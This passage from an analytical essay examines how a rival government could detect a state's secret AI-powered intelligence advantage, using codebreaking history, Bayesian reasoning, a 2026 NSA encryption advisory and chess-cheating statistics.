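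Decrypted Enigma messages had revealed plans for a large raid, but Churchill did not learn from them that the target was Coventry. Air intelligence expected an attack on London or the south of England. Churchill was leaving London that afternoon but turned back because he thought the city would be hit. According to the official history of British intelligence, the RAF worked out the target at about three o'clock from the radio beams that guided the bombers. The RAF attacked German airfields, sent up night fighters and tried to jam the beams, but the jammers used the wrong tone.

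The British had overlooked some clues. A decrypted message contained the code word *Korn*, which analysts didn't recognise as Coventry, and a captured airman had mentioned Coventry and Birmingham as targets. Churchill never decided to sacrifice the city to protect a secret, so the raid doesn't prove that governments will do that. It is a better example of what stronger analysis might have added.

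### Japan's limit at Washington

The 1921–22 naval talks in Washington are much closer to the gas minister's problem. The United States wanted to limit American, British and Japanese battleship fleets to a ratio of 10:10:6, while Japan wanted 10:10:7. Herbert Yardley's Cipher Bureau, a small American codebreaking office in New York, was reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates.

The most valuable telegram, dated November 28, told the delegates to avoid a clash with the United States and to try for 6.5 if they couldn't get 7. If necessary they could accept 6, provided they obtained limits on fortifications in the Pacific. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, could now insist on 6 with much less fear that Japan would walk out.

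In December, Japan agreed to 6 tons of battleships for every 10 American tons. The final treaty allowed the United States 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000. Japan had wanted 7 tons for every 10, which would have given it 367,500 tons. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size allowed. In return for Japan accepting the lower ratio, the United States accepted limits on fortifying its islands in the western Pacific, including Guam and the Philippines, and Japan kept a new battleship, the *Mutsu*.

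How much the codebreakers contributed to this gain is uncertain. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, believed that Japan couldn't afford an arms race with the United States and might have accepted the 10:6 ratio anyway. The Americans also still had to agree to limits on fortifications, which were Japan's condition in the telegram.

The Japanese delegates had little reason for suspicion, because Hughes had publicly proposed the ratio on November 12, before Tokyo sent that telegram. To them, he was just sticking to his opening offer. If he had asked for 7 and suddenly insisted on 6 after November 28, they might have wondered why. The minister selling gas could do the same by opening with a high public demand and using her AI only to decide whether to hold firm.

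Yardley revealed the secret in a book in 1931, two years after the government withdrew support for his bureau. Japan strengthened its ciphers, and American codebreakers later broke those too. But by 1931 the treaty had been in force for years, and the book could not undo what the Americans had gained in the negotiations.

### Soviet messages in storage

Venona, an American project with British help, shows how long stored material can remain useful. In February 1943, the US Army began studying Soviet telegrams, using copies it had been collecting since early in the war. Soviet clerks turned each message into numbers, then disguised them by adding random numbers from a pad. This cipher is unbreakable if nobody uses the same page twice, but in 1942 the Soviet manufacturer of the pads printed duplicates of thousands of pages.

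If two messages *A* and *B* use the same random numbers *K*, subtracting one enciphered message from the other gives (*A* + *K*) − (*B* + *K*) = *A* − *B*. The random numbers cancel out, so a codebreaker can start guessing words in both messages. The work was still extremely slow. Late in 1946 Meredith Gardner, one of the codebreakers, found a list of scientists on the American atomic bomb project in a message sent two years earlier.

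By the time the project ended in 1980, the codebreakers had translated about 2,900 messages, many only partially. They read about half of the Soviet intelligence messages sent between New York and Moscow in 1944, but less than 2% of those from 1942. The decrypts helped identify the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs and the British diplomat Donald Maclean.

In the 1940s, Soviet agents inside the American and British governments told Moscow about Venona, the American project to decrypt Soviet intelligence messages. Moscow could warn its spies and protect its new messages, but it couldn't take back the old ones, and the Americans went on reading them for three more decades. This is the closest precedent for AI analysis of a stored archive, because the Americans kept the archive even though they could no longer surprise the people Moscow had warned.

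Secrecy also limited how the US government could use Venona. Decrypted messages identified Theodore Hall, a young physicist, as another atomic spy. He admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him in 1951, and the government never prosecuted him because it did not want to reveal the decrypts in court and had too little other evidence. AI could often leave a government in this position, with a probable conclusion that it can't show to a judge, a parliament or an ally.

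### Quoting Libya

In April 1986 the American government decided that winning public support was worth revealing that it could read Libyan messages. A bomb in a West Berlin nightclub had killed two American soldiers and a Turkish woman. Nine days later, American aircraft bombed Libya, and President Ronald Reagan described the evidence on television. He said that Tripoli had ordered its embassy in East Berlin on March 25 to carry out an attack. He also said that the embassy had told Tripoli on April 4 that the attack would come the next morning, and had then reported its success.

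Reagan called this evidence "direct", "precise" and "irrefutable". He gave enough detail for any Libyan official with the embassy's files to find the messages he meant. The position of HX 237 could also be traced to particular messages, but Reagan published his details deliberately.

Reagan's speech also added to Iran's doubts about its cipher machines, which came from the same Swiss company as Libya's, Crypto AG. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the company. In 1992 Iran arrested one of its salesmen and held him for nine months, but the CIA's ownership did not become public until 2020. A disclosure meant to persuade one audience can therefore endanger intelligence sources on countries outside the dispute.

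A government that had used AI to infer Libya's role would have had no message to quote. It could have listed the public facts behind the conclusion, which would have been safer but less convincing. It might also have been tempted to describe the AI's record of accurate forecasts, which would have revealed the advantage.

### Where AI differs from codebreaking

None of these rivals proved the other side's advantage from its results alone. Germany blamed its losses on radar and traitors, and its wartime codemakers accepted that their codes had been broken only when Britain announced it in 1974, Times Higher Education reports. Japan learned from a book, the Soviet Union from its agents and Libya from a president's speech. The Allies found out about Naval Cipher No. 3 by matching the text of messages. In most of these cases the rival had another believable explanation for what it saw, such as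 a firm negotiator or a new radar.

Germany shut the Allies out of U-boat messages for ten months in 1942 by changing one cipher machine. A government whose rival used AI to make better judgements would have no comparable change to make, so AI would be harder to counter than codebreaking in this respect.

Secret analysis with AI could also involve fewer people than codebreaking did. Meyer counts 13,000 workers in the two codebreaking centres in Washington and repeats a story that the city's cab drivers knew where the centres were. A few dozen analysts with a secret model would have fewer chances to reveal it in conversation.

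However, a navy can soon check a decrypted position by searching there. An AI system's estimate that a minister will probably give in can be wrong without anyone noticing. The Allies also had thousands of chances to use Enigma decrypts, while a government may have only a few major negotiations before its lead in AI disappears. The estimate of 421 ships saved therefore doesn't indicate how much a government would gain from using AI in diplomacy.

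Rivals' expectations are also different now. German officers thought that breaking Enigma would take too long to be useful, so they started with little suspicion. Every government today knows that its rivals use AI. Governments can therefore imagine a rival's hidden lead more easily, but they can also wrongly attribute its better results to commercial models that anyone can buy.

### Secrets missing from the record

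Historians can study only the secret advantages that somebody eventually revealed. Suppose 100 states had held such advantages, 20 careless and 80 careful. If 90% of the careless cases and 10% of the careful ones became public, the record would contain 18 careless cases and 8 careful ones. A historian relying on that record would conclude that about 70% of holders were careless, when the true figure was 20%.

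The record can also mislead in the opposite direction, because governments and veterans like to publicise their successes. Britain kept its breaking of Enigma secret for almost three decades after the war and then became famous for it. An agency has less reason to declassify files on brilliant analysis that led to nothing. The known cases may therefore overstate how often secret advantages are revealed and how much they were worth.

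The survival of a secret advantage is also weak evidence that the holder's secrecy rules work. Meyer points out that the Allies kept reading Enigma even though Germany had learned of the earlier Polish success, so a source can survive a leak. It may also survive because the rival investigated badly. A holder that credits its own caution could be overconfident against a more capable rival.

Much of the evidence about German codebreaking became available because Germany lost the war. The American study *Evaluation of the Role of Decryption Intelligence in the Operational Phase* used the German decryption service's weekly reports, which the Allies captured at the end of the war. Britain's *Review of the Security of Naval Codes and Cyphers* drew on interrogations of German naval and cryptographic staff. If Germany had not lost, it could have kept the Allies from getting the reports or questioning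 the staff, and they might never have learned how much of their traffic it had read.

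## What indirect signs could reveal it?

A rival that can't read a state's internal reports has to rely on indirect signs of the advantage. These may appear when the state builds its AI, when its analysts start using it, when its leaders act on the results, and when it protects itself against the same methods. A sign is strong if states with the advantage show it much more often than states without it, but most possible signs are common in both.

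### Computers, contracts and recruitment

A large computing centre is hard to hide because satellites can photograph its power lines and cooling equipment. But a photograph doesn't show what the computers are doing. A government might use a secure centre to store old images, design weapons or run its payroll.

Analyzing stored material also takes little computing once a model exists. At an assumed price of $5 per million words, a model could read all 36 million words of the calls in the gas example for $180, or read them a hundred times for $18,000. At the $4 that Lermen and colleagues paid for each of their most expensive searches, an agency could investigate 10,000 foreign officials for about $40,000. This work would use too little electricity for anyone to notice. Training a leading model takes an enormous data centre, but a laboratory that sells AI has one anyway. A new secure centre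 is therefore only weak evidence of an advantage, and not finding one does little to rule an advantage out.

Contracts can show who supplies an agency and what it thinks it lacks, as with the NGA's request for software to detect change across the globe. If an agency asked for the same thing every year and then stopped, a rival might suspect that the agency had found a solution. But it might also have given up, lost the budget or moved the work into a secret contract.

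Recruitment is just as ambiguous. An agency that hires half as many linguists as before may have excellent translation software, or it may be short of money. Outsiders can learn little about what an agency achieves even from knowing that its staff is huge. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) notes that the NSA claims to be the largest American employer of mathematicians, yet outsiders know very little about what those mathematicians have done since the Second World War.

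### Silence where researchers used to publish

In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign physics journals in a university library in Voronezh. Two years earlier he and a colleague had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own, and he wanted to see how other physicists had responded. He found no response. Papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing, including those by the leading American researchers. Flyorov concluded that the United States was secretly working on an atomic bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

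His inference was strong because the field was narrow and had been producing papers regularly. If journals normally carried four papers a month on a subject, chance would produce an empty month about 2% of the time and two in a row about 0.03% of the time. Wartime radar work, which had drawn many physicists away from their usual research, was a less likely explanation. It should have reduced publication in other areas of physics too, and it would not explain why the best-known people in one area all stopped publishing at once.

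Flyorov was right about the project, but he couldn't tell from the journals how well it was going. The first self-sustaining chain reaction was still about eight months away. Moscow also had other evidence, because Soviet spies had been reporting on British bomb research since the autumn of 1941.

The same method would work less well on AI. Laboratories already hide many of their methods from competitors, so silence is normal. A laboratory can also keep publishing while it holds something back. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published research on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had also found separate weaknesses, and they are still withholding the details. A rival counting Anthropic's cryptography papers would have seen no sign that anything was being withheld.

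A halt in publishing would be more revealing if it spread beyond one company. If academics who had published for years on a subject such as predicting negotiations all stopped within a few months of each other and took jobs with the same employer, commercial secrecy would not explain it well. Even then, a rival would know only that somebody thought the subject was worth keeping secret.

### Changes in how an agency works

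Better analysis should change what an agency collects. If old recordings reveal that a warehouse matters, the agency will want new pictures of it. A rival can calculate when a satellite passes overhead, but it usually can't see where the camera is pointing.

Suppose the rival learns, perhaps from an informer, which of its 1,000 similar military sites the holder photographs each day. If the holder photographs 50 a day, a site picked at random has a 5% chance of being among them. If the rival opens three secret depots and the holder photographs each one on its first day, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 8,000. This is strong evidence that the holder knew where to look, but only weak evidence that it used AI, because a spy or a stolen map would have revealed the same sites.

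Reorganisation is an easier sign to see but a less informative one. An agency might move experienced analysts from reading intercepts to checking a machine's conclusions, which would suggest that the agency trusts the machine. But American agencies have publicly announced changes like this, and a model that anyone can buy would be reason enough to make them.

Allies are much better placed than rivals to detect an improvement because they receive some of the finished reports, so they can measure the quality of the analysis directly instead of guessing at it from the results of negotiations. Suppose an ally knows that its partner's yes-or-no predictions are normally right 70% of the time. By the formula for counting wins, it would need about 119 predictions to detect a rise to 80%, which would take 12 weeks at ten predictions a week.

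A state with this advantage has to decide whether to share its best work with allies. It could send weaker reports, but an ally that used to receive a lot and now receives little will ask why. A diplomatic quarrel or stricter secrecy rules could also explain the change. The state might also start asking allies for raw recordings from ten years ago, which would once have seemed useless. This would suggest it had a new way to analyze them, though it might only have bought better transcription software. A rival would learn of any of this only if the ally talked or if the rival had a spy in the ally's government.

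### Fewer surprises and better guesses

A government with better warning should be surprised less often, but surprises are rare. Suppose four serious events normally catch a government unprepared each decade. It would get through a whole year without one about 67% of the time by chance. A rival would have to see seven and a half years without a surprise before the probability of such a run by chance fell below 5%, and a lead in AI might last ten months. A government can also hide its advantage by pretending to be surprised.

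Early preparation for an unlikely event looks more suspicious, such as a state booking tankers of gas a month before a pipeline fails. But a cautious government prepares for many events that never happen. If it prepares for 40 events a year, each with a 5% chance, about two will happen and make it look far-sighted. Six or more would happen by luck only about 1.4% of the time, so six would be real evidence of better forecasting. But the rival can calculate this only if it knows about the 34 preparations for events that never happened, and governments rarely publicise those.

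An offer close to a secret limit, like the minister's $411 against a limit of $412, can be very strong evidence of a secret source, but its strength depends on the number. On the earlier figures, a minister with a source would get that close half the time, 500 times as often as one without. Negotiators like round numbers, so if the limit had been $400, perhaps 30% would have stopped there anyway. The same match would then be less than twice as likely with a source as without one. At the Washington talks, a match was even weaker evidence for the Japanese, because Hughes had announced his figure beforehand.

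Only the side with the secret limit can notice this sign, and it will usually suspect a leak first. It can check how many of its own people knew the figure. If the cabinet had never discussed a limit and three ministers had each privately settled on about $412, no document or conversation could have leaked it, so an offer of $411 would point to good judgement or luck.

Unexplained confidence is another possible sign. If a bold action gains *G* if it succeeds and loses *C* if it fails, it is worth taking only when the chance of success exceeds *C* ÷ (*G* + *C*). Suppose the minister cancels a backup gas contract before the talks, which saves $10 million if they succeed and costs $90 million if they fail. An observer who knows both figures can infer that she thinks success is at least 90% likely. If no public information justifies that confidence, she may have a private reason for it.

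She may also be bluffing, know of another buyer or be overconfident, as many leaders have been. One bold success doesn't rule out these explanations. Ten in a row would be harder to dismiss, since someone who was right only 60% of the time would have about a 0.6% chance of that. But few governments take ten such risks while an AI lead lasts, and an observer rarely knows what a government really gained and lost.

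### Repairs to its own defences

A state that finds a new way to uncover its rivals' secrets may start protecting its own from the same method. If its AI can work out a rival's maintenance schedule from road closures and tender notices, it has a reason to stop publishing similar notices at home. Other states can see this precaution, which suggests a particular ability. But any government can now test commercial models on its own public records, so a state with no lead might take the same precaution.

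The NSA both breaks foreign codes and advises on protecting American ones, so outsiders have long tried to work out what it knows about cryptography from what it recommends. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin calls this reading "tea leaves" in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026). Past attempts have had mixed results.

In the early 1990s, critics accused the NSA of putting a back door in a method it had designed for signing electronic documents. They gave no evidence, and nobody had found a way to put one there two decades later, according to *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015). A later suspicion, about a standard for generating random numbers that the NSA had supported, was correct. The generator was about 1,000 times slower than the alternatives in the same document. In 2007, two Microsoft researchers pointed out that whoever had chosen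 its published constants might be able to predict its output. In 2013, the New York Times reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, showed there was a back door. Reuters then reported that the NSA had secretly paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in its software.

The second suspicion was easier to support than the first, because there was no obvious innocent reason to prefer such a slow method and anyone could check the mathematics of the possible back door. Even so, the outsiders needed a leak to confirm the suspicion.

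A third case was a change in the NSA's advice on encryption. The agency had promoted a group of encryption methods for two decades, but in August 2015 it told organisations that had not yet adopted them not to spend much on doing so. It cited progress in quantum computing, but the sudden change led to speculation that it knew of a secret weakness. Koblitz and Menezes doubted that the agency could break the methods. The Snowden documents, as far as outsiders knew them, contained no sign that it could, and three decades of public research had found no general attack. The NSA would also have been unwise to recommend methods it knew to be weak, because hostile states might find the weakness too. Koblitz had a reason to defend the methods because he had helped to invent them, but the official explanation was plausible and nobody has shown that it was false.

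### December 2 to 5, 2026

On December 2, 2026, the NSA (2026) urged the owners, operators and suppliers of the most sensitive American government systems to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography. Post-quantum cryptography is designed to withstand future quantum computers, which could break much of the encryption that protects the internet today.

The advice alone could have seemed routine. In June, President Trump had signed an order that gave agencies until 2035 to finish the switch to quantum-resistant encryption, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA (2026) had announced other measures against quantum computers about two months before the warning, and a January 1 compliance deadline was approaching (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Governments also change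 their systems slowly. For example, some federal internet addresses still lack a security upgrade that was due by December 2009, nearly seventeen years ago (Hurst, 2026, *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*).

But the NSA also wrote that AI companies had told the government about recent discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, and it listed this threat alongside quantum computing. A rival could therefore learn of the discoveries from the NSA and only had to work out the details.

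Anthropic's November 30 research was an obvious candidate. It concerned lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main new standards. *Days after Anthropic's cryptography breakthrough* (Shao, 2026) reported the warning alongside it. Matishak and Martin wrote that it wasn't clear whether the agencies meant this research, and there were good reasons to doubt that they did. The NSA had mentioned more than one company, its guidance still recommended the lattice-based standards, and Anthropic had said its result had no practical consequences for today's systems.

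The plural "companies" also narrowed the list of possible discoverers. If only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had good enough models, there were four possible combinations of two or more. According to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), eight technology companies issued a statement supporting the warning on the same day. All three were among them, so the statement didn't narrow the list further.

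It was much harder to judge how serious the discovery was. The NSA and two other agencies said jointly that it did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the head of Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, as writing that his company had been "briefed on something" and that it was a big deal. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

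These statements don't necessarily conflict, because cryptographers may call a method broken as soon as an attack needs less work than the method was supposed to require. Suppose breaking a method should take 2¹²⁸ steps and a new attack takes 2¹⁰⁰. That is 268 million times faster, but a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. If the attack took 2⁸⁰ steps, the same computer would need about two weeks. A state might then use it on a few valuable targets without creating a widespread threat.

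Some outsiders also tried to identify the affected methods. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) compared the methods that the NSA told operators to look for with those it would still accept as a stopgap, and reasoned that the weakness must lie in the difference. Hurst replied that the agency's 2025 guidance had already made the same choices, so the new document would probably have contained them with or without a discovery. This is a good objection, because when an agency repeats old advice, only the changes can reveal new knowledge.

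The best confirmation came from an ally on December 3, when British cybersecurity officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery affecting encryption in use. They too saw no immediate threat. Their confirmation made it unlikely that the NSA had exaggerated the discovery just to hurry its suppliers. By December 4, an outsider could reasonably have concluded that at least two AI companies had found a real weakness, probably unrelated to the lattice research. The method, the resources an attack would require and the date of discovery were still secret. Soghoian also raises the question of whether the NSA already knew, and that was secret too.

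On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the warning referred to their findings and that the lattice research was separate. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that the companies and the government coordinated their statements after a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. The companies said they would move their own systems to the new encryption by the first half of 2027, rather than in several years, and their critical systems sooner. A rival might look for this kind of hurried repair. The companies withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, which would have shown how long the US government could have used them in private.

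These four days were an easy test for outsiders, because the government had told them there was something to find. A state that wanted to exploit such a weakness could speed up repairs to its own networks, cite the threat from quantum computers as the reason, and never mention its discovery. The repairs would be hard to hide completely if it bought equipment from ordinary suppliers, who would notice the urgent new specifications. Outsiders can also see changes to public websites, because the opening messages of an encrypted connection show which method the two computers will use to agree on a key. But a rival can't check a closed military network this way.

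### Messages already in storage

Repairing encryption protects new messages but not copies of old ones. The NSA warned on December 2 that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later, and the United States could do the same.

In a typical encrypted conversation, two computers first exchange public values. Each combines what it receives with a secret number of its own, and both arrive at the same key. An eavesdropper can record the public values and the scrambled conversation, but can't calculate the key without solving a very hard mathematical problem. If someone later finds an easy way to solve it, they can read the conversation from the recording alone.

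Anthropic and OpenAI have not disclosed whether their findings apply to this step, so outsiders can't tell whether any stored messages are at risk. The companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so if stored messages are at risk, one from 2014 would be as exposed as one sent yesterday by the same method.

How much a holder could read would depend on the cost of each key. Suppose an agency has recorded 50,000 of the neighbour's encrypted conversations, and each key costs $100,000 to recover. A budget of $50 million would cover 500 of them, or 1%. AI analysis could help the agency choose which ones to decrypt, because records of who called whom, when and for how long are often readable even when the conversation isn't. The agency might pick the calls that the energy minister made on the night before each earlier round of talks. Once decrypted, those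 calls could help it choose the next batch.

The old messages matter more the longer their contents stay sensitive. Suppose the neighbour's foreign ministry uses a weak method from 2012 to mid-2027 and needs each message to stay secret for 25 years. The earliest messages would be sensitive until 2037 and the latest until 2052. Bellovin notes that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, while most people won't care whether someone can read their shopping history in 75 years.

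Hurst points out that a weakness in digital signatures would let an attacker impersonate a server or sign a false software update. But the attacker would have to send the forgery to someone, who might catch it. Decrypting stored messages requires no contact with the victim, so an attacker could do it for years without giving the victim anything to detect. The victim's only remedy would be to change the facts the messages describe, for example by setting a new price limit or replacing an exposed agent.

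There is no public evidence that anyone has used the December findings to read stored messages. If a state had done so, the clearest early sign would probably have been that it was repairing its own systems. The findings show that unreleased models could do important new mathematics, but not that the same models could judge whether a foreign minister was bluffing.

### How the signs compare

The table ranks the signs by how hard they would be to explain without a secret advantage. Most of the weaker ones show that a state is investing heavily in AI, which many states announce anyway. Few signs show how good the results are, and usually only an ally or the rival whose secrets are involved can see those. Even the strongest sign could come from a spy or a broken code, so showing that AI was responsible would take more evidence.

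| Sign, strongest first | Main innocent or alternative explanation | What it mainly reveals | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers that repeatedly match an exact secret limit | A leak, a spy or a round number | Quality of information | Strong for a secret source, weaker for AI |
| More accurate reports shared with an ally | A new human source | Quality of analysis | Strong, but only the ally can measure it |
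| A sudden, unexplained rush to repair its own systems | Quantum computers or an existing deadline | A discovered weakness | Moderate |
| Costly preparation for unlikely events that then happen | Caution, with many wasted preparations | Quality of warning | Moderate if the observer counts the failures |
| New interest in sites that turn out to matter | A spy or a stolen map | Quality of information | Moderate, but hard to observe |
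| Silence in a narrow, once-busy field | Commercial secrecy or a change of subject | Investment | Moderate at best, weak for AI laboratories |
| Confidence that known sources don't explain | Bluff or overconfidence | What leaders believe | Weak unless they are repeatedly right |
| Less sharing with allies | A quarrel or stricter secrecy rules | A possible new secret | Weak |
| Fewer surprises | Luck or a quiet year | Quality of warning | Weak over a short lead |
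| Reorganised analytic staff | Use of commercial AI | Investment | Weak |
| Contracts and recruitment | Ordinary modernisation | Investment | Weak |
| New computing capacity in secure facilities | Storage or other government work | Investment | Very weak |

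## Could a rival confirm its suspicion?

Suppose the neighbour in the gas talks thinks there is a 10% chance that the minister has secret AI. It then sees a sign that is three times as likely if she has it as if she doesn't. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, and Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by three, giving 3 to 9, or 25%. A second independent sign of the same strength would raise the chance to 50%, and a third to 75%. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes CIA-sponsored trials in which analysts used this rule to update similar suspicions.

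### Signs with a common cause

The second step is correct only if the second sign is as surprising after the first as it was before, which is not true of many signs of secret AI. Suppose the neighbour sees a new secure computing centre and a reorganised analytic staff. Suppose also that every state with a secret lead has a large AI programme, but so do a quarter of the states without a secret lead. A state with a large programme shows each sign 90% of the time, and any other state does so 10% of the time.

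The first sign is still three times as likely with a secret lead (90% against 30%), so it raises the estimate to 25%. But a state that has built the centre without having a lead probably has a large programme, and so will probably reorganise its staff too. The two signs together therefore raise the estimate to only 30%. More signs of this kind could never raise it above 31%, because they are evidence only of a large AI programme.

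Zlotnick gives a similar example about warnings of war. A big country threatens a small one for weeks, then moves troops to the border. Before the threats, "no invasion" could have meant either calm or heavy pressure, but the threats ruled out calm. A country that only wants to apply pressure might also move troops, so the movement hardly changes the odds of an invasion. The neighbour should likewise divide "no secret AI" into specific alternatives, such as a spy, a leak or a large programme using commercial models, and look for evidence that distinguishes between them.

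When few states have the advantage, many alarms will be false even if the evidence is good. With the error rates used earlier for counting wins (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection), an alarm would raise the probability that a state has the advantage from 10% to 64%, so more than a third of alarms would be false. If only 1% of states had the advantage, about six in seven alarms would be false. A government that checked 20 states for 12 signs each would get about 12 false alarms even if none of them had the advantage.

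Waiting for more evidence has limits too. Zlotnick notes that evidence about a government's current policy loses value as time passes, and a lead in AI may last only ten months.

### Planting false information

A rival can also create evidence by releasing a distinctive false fact and watching for a reaction. The best-known example is from May 1942, when American codebreakers knew that Japan planned to attack a place it called "AF". They believed this was Midway Island, but some officials in Washington thought it was Samoa, Hawaii or the American west coast. According to the NSA's *Water Shortage* (2021), Admiral Chester Nimitz could not commit his limited forces on a hunch.

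Jasper Holmes, an analyst in Hawaii, suggested telling Midway by undersea cable, which Japan couldn't intercept, to report a water shortage by radio in plain English. On May 22, an American station in Melbourne published its translation of a Japanese message saying that AF had only enough water for two weeks. In *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway*, Parker explains that he couldn't find the orders in the fleet's files, so he had once written that no direct evidence of the ruse existed. Donald Showers, who had sat at the desk next to Holmes, then sent Parker an eyewitness account.

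The reaction showed what "AF" meant and that Japan was listening to Midway's radio, but not that Japan's analysts were good. A better analyst might have asked why a garrison was broadcasting its weakness in plain English and held the report until someone had checked it.

The Americans also saw the reaction only because they were reading Japanese messages. The neighbour would have to watch the minister's behaviour instead. Suppose it mentions a false price limit on one telephone line, and estimates a 40% chance that she would visibly react if she were listening and a 1% chance that she would seem to react by coincidence if she were not. A reaction would raise its suspicion that she is listening from 10% to 82%. No reaction would lower it only from 10% to about 6%, because she might have doubted the figure or deliberately ignored it, like the patient spy in the model by Bils and colleagues.

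An NSA account of a wartime deception shows how hard silence is to interpret. TATE, a German agent under British control, radioed that a drunken naval officer had boasted of laying a minefield near a U-boat meeting point off Ireland. The Germans did not react. They might have disbelieved him, or believed him and seen no need to reply.

Testing the quality of a rival's analysis is harder. The neighbour could plant a false tender notice, a false road closure and a false shipping record that together suggest a broken compressor. Most analysts would never connect them, but a good AI system might. An excellent one might also check them against satellite pictures, detect the deception and advise the minister to do nothing, so the test could reveal a moderately good system but miss the best.

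The neighbour could avoid this problem by scattering clues to something true, but this would risk revealing a real secret. It should first check whether commercial AI models can work out the secret from the clues. If they can, the minister's reaction would not show that she has anything better than those models. If they can't and she reacts anyway, she may have better AI, or a spy may have told her the secret.

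### When every result looks like guilt

A test is useless if the people running it would treat any result as confirmation. In the 1990s the FBI was looking for a Russian spy inside American intelligence and came to suspect Brian Kelley, a CIA officer. CBS News' *To Catch A Spy* reports that the investigators gave him a lie-detector test under a pretext, and he passed. According to his lawyer, they decided he must be the perfect spy. They then sent a man to his door who pretended to be from Russian intelligence and offered to help him escape. Kelley reported the visit the next morning, and his lawyer says they took that as a sign of brilliance too.

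This reasoning breaks a basic rule of probability. Suspicion before a test must equal the average of the possible suspicions after it, weighted by how likely each result is. If passing makes guilt more likely, failing has to make it less likely. A neighbour that treats a reaction as proof of secret AI, and no reaction as proof of restraint, would be making the same mistake. Its suspicion has to fall when it sees no reaction, though the possibility of restraint is a good reason for it to fall only slightly.

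The spy was Robert Hanssen, who worked for the FBI itself. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) found that the FBI had focused on the wrong suspect at the wrong agency from the start. A joint FBI and CIA team had listed 40 CIA employees with access to the compromised operations, but had made no similar list for the FBI. About eight of the roughly 25 investigators believed Kelley, according to CBS News, but a file obtained from Russian intelligence settled the case. It contained a recording of the spy, and someone from the FBI recognised Hanssen's voice.

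### How chess officials detect computer help

A rival could compare the minister's past decisions with what a strong AI would have chosen, instead of setting a trap. Chess officials already make such comparisons to catch players who secretly take moves from an engine (strong chess software). Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, developed the leading method.

*Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025) describes two stages. One is a quick screening that counts how often a player's moves match a chess engine's first choice and measures how much worse the other moves were. The expected match rate rises with the player's rating, but only from 39% for a weak tournament player to 61% for one of the best in the world, so the gap between very good play and suspicious play is small.

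The full test looks at the positions the player actually faced. For each one, a model estimates the probability *r* that an honest player of that strength would choose the engine's favourite move. If the player matched the engine *M* times, the score, as Turk and Polson present it, is:

*z* = (*M* − Σ*r*) ÷ √(Σ*r*(1 − *r*))

The top line is the number of extra matches, and the bottom line is how much that number typically varies by chance. Suppose a player matches the engine in 65 of 100 positions. If *r* was 50% in all of them, *z* is 3, a score that honest players reach about once in 741 tries. But if 20 of the positions had only one sensible move, the expected number of matches rises from 50 to 60 and *z* falls to about 1.1, which is quite normal. ChessBase reports that in the case that made Regan well known, he confirmed that a player accused of cheating had matched the engine unusually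 often, but showed that many of the moves were forced.

Regan treats a score of 2.5 as strong support when there is other evidence, such as a hidden phone, but he would need a score of about 5 to rely on statistics alone. An honest player has about a 1-in-31,574 chance of scoring 4 or more. Prize tournaments produce nearly 100,000 player results a year, so about three honest players should score that high every year.

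The threshold also depends on how common cheating is. Regan (2022), in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, estimates that between one in 5,000 and one in 10,000 players cheat in person, and between one in 50 and one in 100 online. At the lower rates, he calculates that a score of 4 gives odds of only about 3 to 1 that an in-person player cheated, but 300 to 1 for an online player. A rival looking for secret AI has no comparable record of how common it is, so its 10% is a guess.

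### Why occasional help is hard to catch

Suppose a player takes one well-chosen engine move in each of nine games, with 30 scored moves a game and an average *r* of 50%. Those nine moves raise *z* by only about 1.1, even if the player would have got them all wrong without help, and about one honest player in seven reaches a *z* that high by luck. Yet Keren estimates that one such move a game could raise a human player's average score from 0.51 to about 0.63, or roughly one extra point over the nine games.

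Turk and Polson point out that Regan's score only counts the matches, regardless of whether the good moves came in easy positions or hard ones. They propose a test that checks whether a player becomes more accurate just after a position becomes difficult, as someone who consults an engine only when in trouble might. The test keeps a running total that shrinks after an ordinary game and grows after a surprising one. A game that honest play would produce once in 1,000 times multiplies the total by almost 18. Flagging a player when the total reaches 100 keeps the chance of accusing an honest one below 1%, however long the officials watch.

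In simulated matches of up to 60 games, this test caught 98% of players with blatant help and 46% of those with moderate help, but almost none with subtle help. The simulated cheats followed the pattern the test looks for, but a real cheat who knew about the test could break that pattern by sometimes taking help in easy positions.

A normal score doesn't prove that a player was honest, either. In 2022, the world champion Magnus Carlsen lost to Hans Niemann in St. Louis, and a cheating dispute followed. Regan found that Niemann's play was within the expected range, but Time notes that Regan was not exonerating him.

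### What statecraft lacks

The timing test could help find secret AI, because a holder that saves its advantage for important decisions would also improve when it mattered most. But 60 games with 40 scored moves each contain 2,400 decisions. A foreign minister may not make that many important decisions in a career, and each is made under different conditions. For screening, Regan is comfortable with 50 positions but prefers 100, which usually takes four games.

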